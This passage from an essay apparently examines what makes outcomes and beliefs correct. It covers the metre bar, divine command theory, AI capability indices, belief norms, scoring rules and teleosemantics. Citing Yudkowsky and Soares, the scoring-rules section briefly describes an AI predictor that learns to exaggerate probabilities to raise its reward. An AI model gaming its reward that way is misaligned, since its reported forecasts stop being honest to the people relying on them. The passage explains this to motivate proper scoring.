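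A drift of this size wouldn't matter in a shop, but the units of force, energy and electrical power all depended on the kilogram. The 2019 definition uses the Planck constant, a fixed quantity from quantum physics, so dirt on an object can no longer change the unit.

Müller doubts that anyone ever took these definitions quite literally. Suppose that the standard bar had fallen off a table and bent, shortening it by 0.1%. If a metre is whatever length the bar has, the bar is still a metre long, but London is now further from New York, sound travels faster, and every two-metre pipe is longer. Metrologists would have said that the bar was damaged, and they had made copies partly to guard against such accidents. When they compared the 1889 bar with its copies, they found that it had shrunk by half a thousandth of a millimetre. They could not have discovered this if "metre" simply meant the bar's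 length at any given moment. Müller concludes that a whole network of bars and methods of comparison set the length of the metre, a role that philosophers attribute to a single bar.

NIST and Müller agree more than they seem to. The official definition determined what number to write down, but the metrologists also wanted the unit to stay the same. They replaced the objects that defined it because those objects were not stable enough.

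### Whether the standard metre is a metre long

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks that the standard metre in Paris is the one thing we can call neither one metre long nor not one metre long. The reasoning is that "the table is two metres long" means "the table is twice as long as that bar", so calling the bar itself one metre long would mean only that it is as long as it is. Wittgenstein adds the example of a colour sample that people use to explain the word "sepia". He regards the sample as a tool for describing colours, not one of the things described. Müller argues that Wittgenstein was only illustrating a point about language and never endorsed the claim about the metre, but most philosophers have taken him to mean it.

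Saul Kripke replied in *Naming and Necessity* that if the bar is 39.37 inches long, it must be a metre long. On his account, people used the bar to fix which length "one metre" refers to. After that, the term is a rigid designator, meaning that it picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "The length of the bar" isn't rigid, because the bar could have had a different length. If someone had heated it just before the definition took effect, it would have been longer than what we call a metre. So the fact that the bar is a metre long is contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. Kripke thought that the person who set up the system would still know this fact without measuring anything.

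Salmon (1988), in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, accepts that it is a contingent fact that the bar is one metre long, but denies that anyone could know this just by defining the word. Someone who has heard of the bar but never seen it could use it to define "metre" while imagining that it is as long as a bus. She would know that she calls the bar's length "one metre", whatever that length is, but this is knowledge about her own use of words. To find out how long the bar is, she would have to look at it or ask someone.

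The same is true of a stipulated standard of correctness. If people define "correct" as "what this judge would approve of", they know immediately that the judge's approvals are correct, but they can't learn from the definition what the judge would approve of.

Kripke's version also includes a date, since the metre is the length the bar had at a particular time. The definition of the kilogram had no date, so the unit changed whenever the cylinder's mass did. Anyone who uses a person as a standard of correctness has to choose between a dated and an undated definition. If that person's opinions change next year, the person becomes mistaken under the dated definition, whereas different things become correct under the undated one.

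### From the metre to correctness

The argument is an analogy with the metre. Before the French chose a standard, nothing made any length "a metre", and they could have chosen a different one. Once they had chosen, whether a table was a metre long was a fact, and anyone who disagreed with it was wrong. By the same reasoning, people could choose a standard of correctness, such as a person, a text or a list of goals, and whether an outcome was correct would then be a fact. An intelligent system would be one that tends to produce outcomes that meet the standard.

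The choice of a unit is harmless because units convert. People who measure in inches and in metres get different numbers, but multiplying metres by 39.37 gives inches, and they never disagree about which of two tables is longer. Alice's and Bob's utility functions for pizza don't convert like this. We can change the unit and the zero of Alice's scale by multiplying all her numbers by a positive number and adding a constant, but pepperoni will still be at the top of her scale, and it is at the bottom of Bob's.

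Choosing between Alice's standard and Bob's is therefore more like choosing whether to measure length or weight than choosing between metres and inches. Choosing a reference machine for Legg and Hutter's measure is similar, since the choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

The bar also gave a name to one particular length, but things had lengths before it existed. Before there were metres, people could lay two sticks side by side to see which was longer, or put several short ones end to end to match a long one. The results didn't depend on the choice of unit. It's hard to find an equivalent for correctness in general. One estimate of the number of beans in a jar can be closer to the truth than another, regardless of convention. But no procedure ranks two careers, or two ways for a war to end, until someone has said what matters about them.

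The best-supported step of the argument is that correctness is objective once a standard has been chosen, though measurement needs more than a unit. Beauchemin and Staley, in *How uncertainty and underdetermination allow measurement to produce useful results*, give the example of measuring a diameter with a caliper. The measurer has to decide whether to correct for the temperature of the object, the temperature of the caliper, the roughness of the contact and any looseness in the jaws. Each decision can change the result. In their account, investigators work out how much the result would vary under different reasonable decisions and report a range. Applying a standard of correctness requires similar decisions. If a text chosen as the standard doesn't cover a new case, readers have to decide how to extend it.

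When a standard gives a clear answer, the answer is objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. This is true of every clear standard, including bad ones. If a school decides that the correct answer to every sum is 7, it is an objective fact that a pupil who answers 4 to 2 + 2 is wrong by the school's standard.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. This is an operational definition, which identifies a quantity with a procedure for measuring it. He meant it as a starting point that further observation would extend. As evidence that the tests measured something, he noted that people who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on another, and that an adult's score changed little when the test was repeated. He compared intelligence to power in physics,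 the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to machines that put the power to use. Some competent US army surgeons had low scores, and he inferred that they had taken longer to acquire their skill.

Boring didn't keep strictly to his own definition. He says that the tests measure intelligence "roughly although not very finely", and that they start to be fairly accurate at about the age of five. If intelligence were just whatever the tests measure, they couldn't measure it roughly. He was already assuming that intelligence was something separate from the scores, just as the metrologists assumed a constant length that their bar no longer matched.

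A strict operationalist also has trouble when there is more than one test. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, note that on a coherent version of the view, purely empirical measures can't show that two instruments measure the same property. A tape measure and a laser would measure two different properties, both called "length", whose values happened to agree. There would be even less reason to say that two intelligence tests measure the same property if their results agreed only moderately.

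So it matters whether a single quantity explains the agreement. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, and this could be due to one underlying athletic ability or to a mixture of stamina, strength and practice. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two camps in the equivalent debate about intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single, universal capacity and that we can rank very different systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to its setting, with no common scale. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for positions in between, and say researchers often reveal their view through their choice of tests without stating it.

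The desert ant is a good example for the pluralists. It finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled, which works well in a landscape with no features but would work terribly in a forest, with obstacles and plenty of landmarks. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the analyst's description. Barack and Jaegle side with the pluralists, holding that systems adapted to different niches are difficult to compare and that the comparison may not even make sense.

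Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If we can judge a creature only by how well it copes in its own setting, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Each side may be right about some comparisons. If one chess program beats another at every time limit and is no worse at anything else, it is better, and we don't need a common scale to say so. However, a Clark's nutcracker can remember where it stored thousands of seeds, while a child can't do that but can read. We can't say which of them is more intelligent until we decide how much each ability counts. Any two sticks, by contrast, can be compared in length without such a decision.

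### Scales for AI systems

People who track progress in AI need scales whether or not this debate has an answer. The simplest scale is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is a real quantity with a meaningful zero, and anyone who counts properly will get the same number. Among language models of similar design and training, more operations generally mean a more capable model. Counting neurons works similarly for animals, since brain size is a rough guide to intelligence within the human genus but would rank elephants above people. The operation count also measures what went into a model, not what comes out. A developer could use an enormous number of operations to train a model to give wrong answers.

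The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses results on many benchmarks. The approach, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. A statistical model places the capability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. A system should score well on benchmarks far below it on the scale and badly on those far above it.

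Such a model doesn't determine where zero is or how big a unit is. If we added 5 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would the predicted scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between them, and zero is six and a half gaps below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Celsius scale used to be defined the same way, with 0 and 100 assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water. Just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, a model with a score of 150 isn't a quarter more capable than one with 120. Epoch AI warns that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves, though comparisons between models are meaningful.

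The two anchor models have the same status as the kilogram cylinder. In Epoch AI's table of top scores, the original GPT-4 has 126.19, with an uncertainty range of 120.78 to 130.06, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and no range. It has no range because the scale fixes its score at 130, not because anyone knows more about it. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1 on the statistical model's raw scale, GPT-5, the other anchor, is at 3, and a newer model is at 4, then the newer model scores 160. If new evidence moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to 0.5 and changes nothing else, it keeps its 130 and the newer model drops to 158.

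Epoch AI could choose new anchors, as metrologists did with the kilogram. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how the index would work once models had mastered the current benchmarks, and was told that the plan was roughly to keep the present scaling as new benchmarks were added. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.48 on that scale, which is above GPT-5 by a little over three-fifths of the gap between the two anchor models.

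METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures them by human working time. A model's "time horizon" is, roughly, how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Everyone already understands hours, and twice as many hours is twice as long. But someone still has to choose the tasks, the people to time and the success rate. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes a person many minutes, so a pocket calculator with a big enough display would have a long time horizon on a set of such tasks.

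According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between the two anchor models equal four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in task length. The index is linear, meaning that a 10-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Steady progress on the index therefore means exponential growth in METR's time horizon. If intelligence were a quantity like length, there would be a fact about which scale showed its true rate of growth. But both scales could just be useful summaries of how often models succeed at tasks that people selected.

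Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality, meaning performance across a wide range of tasks, instead of intelligence. They found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, didn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Measuring generality avoids assuming a hidden capacity, but an average over tasks still depends on which tasks it includes and how often each appears.

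Dhar and colleagues also want to distinguish a system that fails only on the hardest tasks from one that fails only on trivial ones, which an average score can't do. Their formula measures how widely a system's successes are spread across difficulty levels, and counts a smaller spread as more general. But the formula doesn't make this distinction either. If tasks are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, a system that solves everything up to 5 and nothing above gets a generality of about 0.31, and so does one that solves everything above 5 and nothing below. A system that solves every task gets only about 0.11, so the formula ranks it as the least general of the three, which is wrong on any reasonable meaning of "general".

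### God as the standard of goodness

The most thorough use of the metre as a model for a standard of value comes from the philosophy of religion. Divine command theory holds that actions are right because God commands them. An objection that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro* is that cruelty would then be right if God commanded it. If the reason God would never command it is that cruelty is wrong, there seems to be a standard of right and wrong that doesn't depend on God.

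William Alston suggested that defenders of divine command theory could say that God's commands create our duties, but God himself is the standard of goodness, and a loving God wouldn't command cruelty. Alston contrasts two kinds of word. A shape is a triangle if it fits a general description, such as having three straight sides. A table is a metre long, on his simplified history, because it matches a particular metal bar in Paris. He thinks "good" works like "a metre long", with God in place of the bar. Asking why God's character should be the standard would then be as misguided as asking why the bar's length should count as a metre.

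Koons (2012), in *Can God's Goodness Save the Divine Command Theory from Euthyphro?*, points out that the real bar doesn't fit this model, since its makers were trying to match an earlier definition based on the Earth. But he grants Alston an imaginary history in which the bar came first. In that history, a certain length counts as a metre because the bar has it, so we can't explain why the bar is a metre long by saying that it has that length. By analogy, if being loving is good because God is loving, we can't also say, as Alston does, that God is good because he is loving. Koons argues that if we set aside love, justice and mercy, nothing is left for God's goodness to consist in, and calling God good has no more content than calling him "fnord".

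This objection seems hasty, because the two explanations can answer different questions. The bar is a metre long because of its length, and that length counts as "a metre" because people used the bar to pick it out. Alston could similarly say that God's goodness consists in being loving, and that being loving counts as goodness because God is the standard.

This reply would create another problem for Alston, as Morriston (2001) helps to show in *Must There Be a Standard of Moral Goodness Apart from God?* If Kripke is right, the bar serves only to pick out a length. Someone could destroy it, and other sticks of that length would still be a metre long. So if God picks out goodness in the same way, kindness would still be good even if God didn't exist, which Alston's proposal was supposed to rule out.

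Morriston also objects that any stick of the right length would have served as well as the bar, whereas Alston doesn't think anyone else could have served as well as God. The natural explanation is that only God is perfectly loving and just, but then love and justice seem to be the real standard. Alston replies that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and that stopping at God is no more arbitrary than stopping at a principle. Morriston accepts that explanations have to stop but thinks this one can stop at love and justice, since adding God complicates the theory without making those traits a better standard.

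Büttner and Dolby (2025), in *A Critique of the Neo-Platonist Theory of Moral Value*, explain why the comparison fails by distinguishing two ways an example can contribute to a definition. It can be a defining sample, which is part of the definition, as the metre bar once was for the metre, or it can only inspire the definition. Edison's machine inspired the word "phonograph", but the word means a device that plays recorded sound from a rotating disc, and it would keep that meaning if Edison's machine were destroyed. God is more like Edison's machine than like the metre bar. In practice, believers compare people with descriptions of God in scripture, not with God directly, and the descriptions would give the same results whether or not they were true.

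Using descriptions also causes problems. The description can't include "morally perfect", because the definition would then be circular, just as we can't define the standard metre as the stick that is one metre long. Someone also has to decide which similarities matter. Most people wouldn't count a sense of humour as a moral character trait, but a monk in Umberto Eco's *The Name of the Rose* regards laughter as a vice. Stories about what God or Jesus did in particular cases can also support many different general rules, which was a difficulty for ACI and its precedents too. Büttner and Dolby argue that people who make these decisions by asking what is good are already using a standard of goodness other than the example.

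### Why a standard may give no reason to care

Learning that a shelf is 90 cm long gives a carpenter no reason to change it unless she wants it to fit somewhere, and nobody considers this a defect in the metre. But people who call an action good, or an outcome correct, usually mean to recommend it, and a definition that only specifies when the word applies leaves out the recommendation. Büttner and Dolby point out that if "good" meant "similar in character to God", someone could sincerely call a person good while disapproving of everything about them, because the word would only describe a resemblance.

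Such a definition also makes real disagreements look like confusions about words. People who argue over whether a billion has nine zeros or twelve can stop once they notice that they are using the word differently. A Christian and a utilitarian (who judges actions by how much well-being they produce) can't settle a moral argument this way. Büttner and Dolby imagine someone whose moral models are Lenin, Frantz Fanon and the young Malcolm X instead of Jesus and Socrates. If "good person" is defined by reference to Jesus and Socrates, this person has misunderstood the phrase. It seems more accurate to say that they understand it and have different values.

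The same problem arises for any definition of "good" by a condition that things have to meet, whether the condition refers to God or is secular. Büttner and Dolby lean toward the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that to call something good is to commend it. People with different standards can then mean the same thing by the word, because they all use it to express approval. But a commendation isn't true or false in the way a measurement is, so on this view choosing an object as the standard couldn't make "this is good" a matter of fact, as choosing the bar did for "this is a metre long".

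The analogy works much better for conventions. Dictionaries and usage determine the correct spelling of "metre". People could have settled on a different spelling, as Americans did, but it's now a fact that "meeter" is wrong. Most people also have a reason to follow the convention, because they want others to understand them and not to think them careless. The metre gives manufacturers a similar reason, since a bolt made in one country has to fit a nut made in another. In both cases, the reason comes from what people want and from other people's use of the same standard, so someone who writes only for himself has no such reason to use the standard spelling.

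A definition of intelligence might not need to supply reasons. A company that only wants to rank AI systems can define correct outcomes as those its own graders approve, and the resulting ranking may be objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky's imaginary pebble-sorters, who care only about having the right number of pebbles in a heap, could rank systems just as objectively by their skill at making correct heaps. But a customer who doesn't care about pebbles would have no reason to buy the top-ranked system.

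## What makes a belief correct

Alice's and Bob's tastes in pizza don't affect which beliefs about a closed pizza box are correct. The usual explanation is that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Bernard Williams expressed this idea in 1973 by saying that belief aims at truth, and Ralph Wedgwood later argued that the standard is part of what a belief is. Some philosophers think belief aims at knowledge instead, but they also count false beliefs as failures because nobody can know a falsehood.

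A belief can be well supported and still be incorrect. Suppose the pizza shop prints the topping on every box and has not made a mistake in ten years. Alice reads "pepperoni" and believes it, but today somebody used the wrong box and the pizza is pineapple. Her belief is justified, meaning she has good reason to hold it, but it is false. Bob ignores the label and believes the pizza is pineapple because he dreamt about pineapples, so his belief is correct but unjustified. Over a thousand boxes, Alice's method would almost always give the right answer and Bob's would do no better than chance, so a definition of intelligence as a tendency to be correct favours Alice, even though Bob was right this time.

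### Where the truth standard comes from

If a butler is innocent, a juror who believes he is guilty has made a mistake, but a detective who assumes he is guilty to see what would follow has not, and neither has a novelist who imagines it. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, explain the difference by two features of belief. The first is that favourable evidence tends to produce and strengthen beliefs, while unfavourable evidence tends to remove them. The second is that anyone who thinks of a state of mind as a belief thereby applies the standard that it is correct if and only if it is true.

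Their main argument for including the standard in the concept relies on a feature of belief they call transparency, which means that the question of whether to believe something gives way to the question of whether it is true. For example, someone who wonders whether to believe that the president is telling the truth can settle the matter only by asking whether he is. Assuming lacks this feature, because a detective may have good reasons to assume something she knows is false.

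When someone is deciding what to believe, only the evidence seems relevant. Shah and Velleman think the responsiveness of beliefs to evidence can't explain this. People sometimes believe things because they want them to be true, so a state can be a belief while responding to evidence only loosely. If the concept of belief required only loose responsiveness, someone deciding what to believe could also give weight to how pleasant the belief would be. Requiring a much tighter response would explain why only the evidence seems relevant, but then wishful beliefs wouldn't count as beliefs. Shah and Velleman propose that a person who asks "Should I believe this?" is using the concept of belief and so has to apply the truth standard, while someone who drifts into a wishful belief never asks that question.

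The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that this makes the truth standard unusually powerful. People recognise many norms without acting on them, such as those about exercise or punctuality, but Shah and Velleman need a norm that takes effect whenever someone has it in mind.

Velleman had earlier tried to derive the standard from an aim. If believing something meant accepting it with the aim of accepting only truths, a false belief would fail as an arrow fails when it misses its target. But people form most beliefs without aiming at anything, as when someone sees rain and believes that it is raining. We could stretch "aim" to cover any mechanism that tracks the truth, as eyesight does, but how a mechanism works doesn't by itself settle what its results ought to be. Shah pressed this point, and Velleman gave up the derivation.

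Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, denies that belief aims at truth by comparing believing with guessing. A guess does aim at truth, and the guesser can balance that aim against others. A quiz contestant who is short of time might decide to stop thinking and guess, but nobody can decide in this way to stop thinking and believe. A large reward for believing that today is not sunny gives people a reason to try to believe it, but they can't count the reward as a consideration against its being sunny. Defenders of the aim have replied that people do sometimes weigh it against other aims, while Shah and Velleman explain the difference in control by noting that a guess is an act and a belief is a state. The second reply explains why people can't believe something just by deciding to, but not why a reward seems so irrelevant.

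All of these views hold that the truth standard comes with belief itself, but Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that any obligation to believe the truth comes from outside belief. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about how to cure diseases because patients' lives depend on them, which is an ordinary moral reason. Papineau wants to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing because he follows the team. But he thinks nothing would be wrong with his having a false belief about the kings of ancient Assyria if he never acted on it and never told anyone. He would call the belief "incorrect", as long as the word means only that it is false.

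Papineau gives the example of John, whose family is prone to an untreatable cancer. John has the cancer but feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it, and never takes the simple test for it. If learning the truth would only make him miserable and would make no practical difference to anyone, Papineau sees nothing wrong with his ignorance. Other people may still call the belief unjustified. Papineau compares this to calling a chess move "best", which assumes that winning is worthwhile. If a player doesn't care about winning and a win would badly upset the opponent, the best move may not be the one to make.

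Truth norms also face objections about what they require and whether they can guide people. "You ought to believe something if and only if it is true" would require everyone to believe every truth, including the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn. Daniel Whiting's version says that you may believe something if and only if it is true, which forbids false beliefs without requiring omniscience. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that even this gives no guidance, because a person has to decide whether something is true before she can tell whether she may believe it. Papineau answers that the norm can guide people indirectly, through advice such as "consult experts" or "consider the alternatives". Alice follows such advice when she reads the label on the box, but she can follow it perfectly and still end up with a false belief.

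Papineau seems right that John has done nothing wrong, but his account doesn't explain transparency. John can avoid the test, yet he can't settle whether he has cancer by reflecting that he would be happier without it. The truth standard may belong to belief as the rules belong to chess. The rules make it illegal to move a bishop sideways, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. The dispute is about whether people have reason to avoid false beliefs. It doesn't affect which beliefs are correct, and John's is incorrect on every view here.

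### Degrees of belief

A forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.8 isn't simply right if it rains or wrong if it doesn't. We can still score it against the weather, but some scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe.

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares frame the problem as training an AI to predict. If the AI's reward equals whatever number it gives the right answer, it will learn to give every answer an enormous number. Requiring the numbers to add up to 1 makes them look like probabilities, but the AI can still get a higher average reward by exaggerating. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8. A forecaster who reports 1 scores 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8. One who reports 0.8 scores 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement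 mistakenly prints 0.64 for this sum.)

The logarithmic rule removes the incentive. The mark is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect mark is 0, and all others are negative. Reporting 0.8 earns ln 0.8, about −0.22, when it rains and ln 0.2, about −1.61, when it doesn't, for an average of about −0.50. Reporting 0.99 earns an almost perfect mark when it rains, but −4.61 when it doesn't, and the average falls to about −0.93. Reporting 1 earns a mark of negative infinity if it doesn't rain.

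The same thing happens for any probability. If a forecaster thinks that the chance of rain is p and reports q, the mark they expect is

$$p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The expression is highest there, so the forecaster expects to do best by reporting p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

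Other proper rules can rank the same two forecasters differently. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it is the only one whose marks don't depend on how we divide up a question. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8, and dry ground a probability of 0.5 if the sky is blue. The sky turns out blue and the ground dry. If we mark these as two questions, the forecast gets −0.223 and −0.693, which add up to −0.916. If we mark them as one question about the combination, which has a probability of 0.4, the forecast gets ln 0.4, which is also −0.916.

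Proper scoring encourages honesty, but an honest forecast can still be poor. Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten, and three forecasters all report exactly what they think. The first gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day and scores −5.0 over the ten days. The second knows nothing about the weather, gives rain 0.5 every day and scores −6.9. The third has a much better model of the atmosphere, gives 0.99 each day to what then happens, and scores −0.1. The scores depend on how much probability each forecaster put on the truth, so forecasts have the same standard of correctness as ordinary beliefs, except that they can meet it to different degrees. Whether 0.8 was a reasonable forecast is a separate question, as it was with Alice's belief about the box. It was reasonable for someone who knew only that it rains on four days out of five.

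### Beliefs that make actions succeed

We can check whether a forecast of rain is correct only if we know that it is about rain. A belief is true or false only if it has a truth condition, which is the way the world has to be for the belief to be true. The truth condition of a written forecast comes from the meanings of its words. But animals have no words, and even a person's belief is presumably a brain state. Something has to make that state a belief about rain rather than something else.

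Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that we can explain what makes a belief correct by looking at the action it causes. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) quotes his example of a chicken that treats a kind of caterpillar as poisonous. The chicken's behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars really are poisonous, and Ramsey thought this is why it is appropriate to say that the chicken believes they are. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. In his version, called success semantics, when a belief and a desire together cause an action, the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire. If I want cookies and a belief makes me go to the cupboard, the belief's truth condition is that there are cookies in the cupboard, because that would make the trip a success.

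A false belief can still lead to something good. A traveller who has the wrong departure time in mind might miss a flight that later crashes, and so be saved by her mistake. Her belief still counts as false under success semantics, which ties truth to what would guarantee success in the action she was trying to perform, which was catching the plane.

One difficulty is that people never act on a single belief. My trip to the cupboard also depends on my beliefs about where the kitchen is and whether I can reach the shelf. Defenders reply that each belief contributes to many actions. The belief that there are cookies in the cupboard might send me to the kitchen when I'm hungry, make me lock the cupboard when a toddler visits, and stop me from buying more at the shop. We can then work out the belief's truth condition by comparing these cases.

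A harder problem is that I can fail even if all my beliefs are true. The cupboard might be locked, and I might never have thought about whether it was. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. If the cupboard is locked, that belief is false, so success semantics can still hold that true beliefs guarantee success.

Nanay thinks that this reply fails however we understand the extra belief. If it is a belief that people need to have before they will act, it is too weak to guarantee success, because people often act when they think they have only a chance of succeeding. If it is defined as whatever further belief would guarantee success, true beliefs guarantee success only because we have added "and the action will succeed" to the list. Dokic and Engel argue in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* that the truth of a person's beliefs can guarantee success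 without the person explicitly having every condition in mind. People then wouldn't need to think explicitly about locks, but it's difficult to see how the guarantee could cover a lock about which they have no belief at all.

Nanay's solution returns to something closer to Ramsey's proposal, which was never meant for beliefs that people put into words. He applies the idea only to the states that immediately guide action, such as the one that directs a hand toward a cup. These states can be correct or incorrect, and correct ones make it more likely that the hand will reach the cup. The idea seems hard to extend much further without adding to it, because a belief about the kings of Assyria has a truth condition even if no action of Papineau's will ever depend on it.

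Peter Godfrey-Smith also objected to theories of this kind on the grounds of circularity. We often explain people's success by saying that they had true beliefs, but this explanation looks empty if a true belief is by definition one that leads to success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends these theories, arguing that the definitional link is part of what allows beliefs to explain success. In the theory's favour, a belief's truth condition depends on many actions. Saying that I found the cookies because I was right about the cupboard connects this success with others, such as keeping them from the toddler, so it tells us more than that I succeeded.

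### The frog and the pellet

Another way to connect beliefs with success is through evolution. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts spread through the population by pumping. A heart that stops pumping still has this function, which is why we can say it is malfunctioning. Teleosemantics applies the same idea to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, in these theories, what a state represents depends on functions, which usually come from natural selection but can also come from learning.

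Defining what a state represents by its function is attractive because it explains how thoughts can be mistaken. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in the dark and thinks it is a cat. If her thought has the function of occurring in response to cats, it has failed to perform that function, just as a heart can fail to pump blood. A cruder theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, can't explain her mistake. Since the fox caused her thought, that theory implies that thoughts of this type are about cats or small foxes, so Joan is right, and by the same reasoning no thought could ever be mistaken.

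Ruth Millikan explains what a representation means by how animals use it. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. The dive helps them only if there is danger nearby, so the slap means danger. It has this meaning even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as real dangers were common enough in the past for diving to benefit beavers overall. Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), by contrast, treats what an animal's surviving ancestors did as right. For Millikan, past success determines what the slap means, but a particular slap is correct only if there is danger nearby when the beaver makes it.

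A frog will snap at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past it. Millikan argues that the snapping can do its job of feeding the frog only if food is there, so the frog's visual state means something like "frog food here" and is wrong about the pellet. Karen Neander instead bases the state's meaning on what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. The system can't detect nutrition, but it responds to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection favoured that response because such things were often edible. On her theory the state means "something small, dark and moving here", which is true of the pellet.

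So the frog has made a mistake according to Millikan and has seen correctly according to Neander. They agree about everything that happened but use different standards of correctness. On Neander's account, a frog can still misrepresent things. For example, a frog with a certain kind of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand, which is not small.

Paul Pietroski invented a case against Millikan's answer. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation allows some of them to detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to look at the red sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu therefore represents the absence of snorf, even in a kimu that has never met one. If someone planted a red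 flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk toward it. Neander's theory implies that they would be correctly representing the flag as red, while Millikan's implies that they would be wrongly representing the snorf as absent.

Millikan accepts the consequence, pointing out that an animal has to be able to represent things it can't directly detect. A tortoise can presumably represent something as food, even though nutritional value is invisible. Neander argues that her own answer fits the science of vision better, because researchers explain how an animal sees by starting with the surface features of objects. Both points are reasonable, and they may concern different things, since the frog's eye detects a moving speck while the frog as a whole is trying to eat.

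Papineau combines selection with success semantics. He first defines the content of a desire as the effect that past selection or learning favoured it for producing. A desire is for food, for example, because it has tended to produce eating. A belief's truth condition is then roughly what guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them, so the locked cupboard is a problem for this theory too. The theory also has trouble with new desires. Natural selection has never favoured a desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, for example. Papineau could reply that this desire is built from simpler concepts that already have content, but someone would have to work out the details.

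None of these functions implies that anyone ought to do anything. A biologist can say that a damaged heart isn't doing what hearts are for without blaming the heart, and most defenders of teleosemantics think false representations can be described in the same way. So Papineau can defend teleosemantics and still deny that there are norms of belief. Selection explains what would make John's belief about his health true or false, but whether it matters if the belief is true depends on John's interests.

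The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Swampman, a perfect copy of a human being that forms by chance from matter in a swamp. He talks, recognises rain and goes to the cupboard when he wants cookies. But he has no ancestors and hasn't learned anything, so none of his brain states has a function. If content comes from functions, nothing he thinks is about anything, and he can't be right or wrong about whether it's raining. Most people find this hard to accept, since he behaves exactly as someone with beliefs would.

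Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation actually is, like the theory that water is H2O. We can imagine a different chemical that looks, tastes and flows exactly like water, but that doesn't show that water isn't H2O. The comparison helps with fictional cases, but it's much easier to say that the imaginary chemical isn't water than to say that Swampman has no belief about the rain when he puts up an umbrella.

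The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats the problem more as a choice. It develops a version of teleosemantics from an earlier post, *Teleosemantics!*, in which a symbol means whatever something has optimized it to reflect accurately. "Optimized" can refer to a thing's history or to its present structure. If history counts, Swampman's first thoughts are meaningless, but his brain would soon start adjusting his thoughts to fit his surroundings, which could give them meaning. If structure counts, his thoughts have meaning from the start. But gas molecules somewhere in the universe must occasionally drift into the shape "1+1=2", and that shape would then seem to have a meaning too.

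A commenter on the essay suggested a way to avoid both results. Swampman's eyes produce signals and his muscles respond to them, while nothing in the gas produces or uses the message. If producing and using signals is enough for content, Swampman can have beliefs and the gas can't. The commenter admitted that it might then be unclear which of several possible users of a signal determines its content. The frog's history was supposed to settle such questions, and a theory that ignores history can't use it to do so, though Millikan and Neander disagreed about the frog even with its history.

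### Whether truth depends on what we care about

If what an animal's states represent depends on what its ancestors needed, truth may seem to depend on needs or goals. Gordon Seidoh Worley argues for something like this in his book *Fundamental Uncertainty*, but his argument uses an old puzzle about knowledge.

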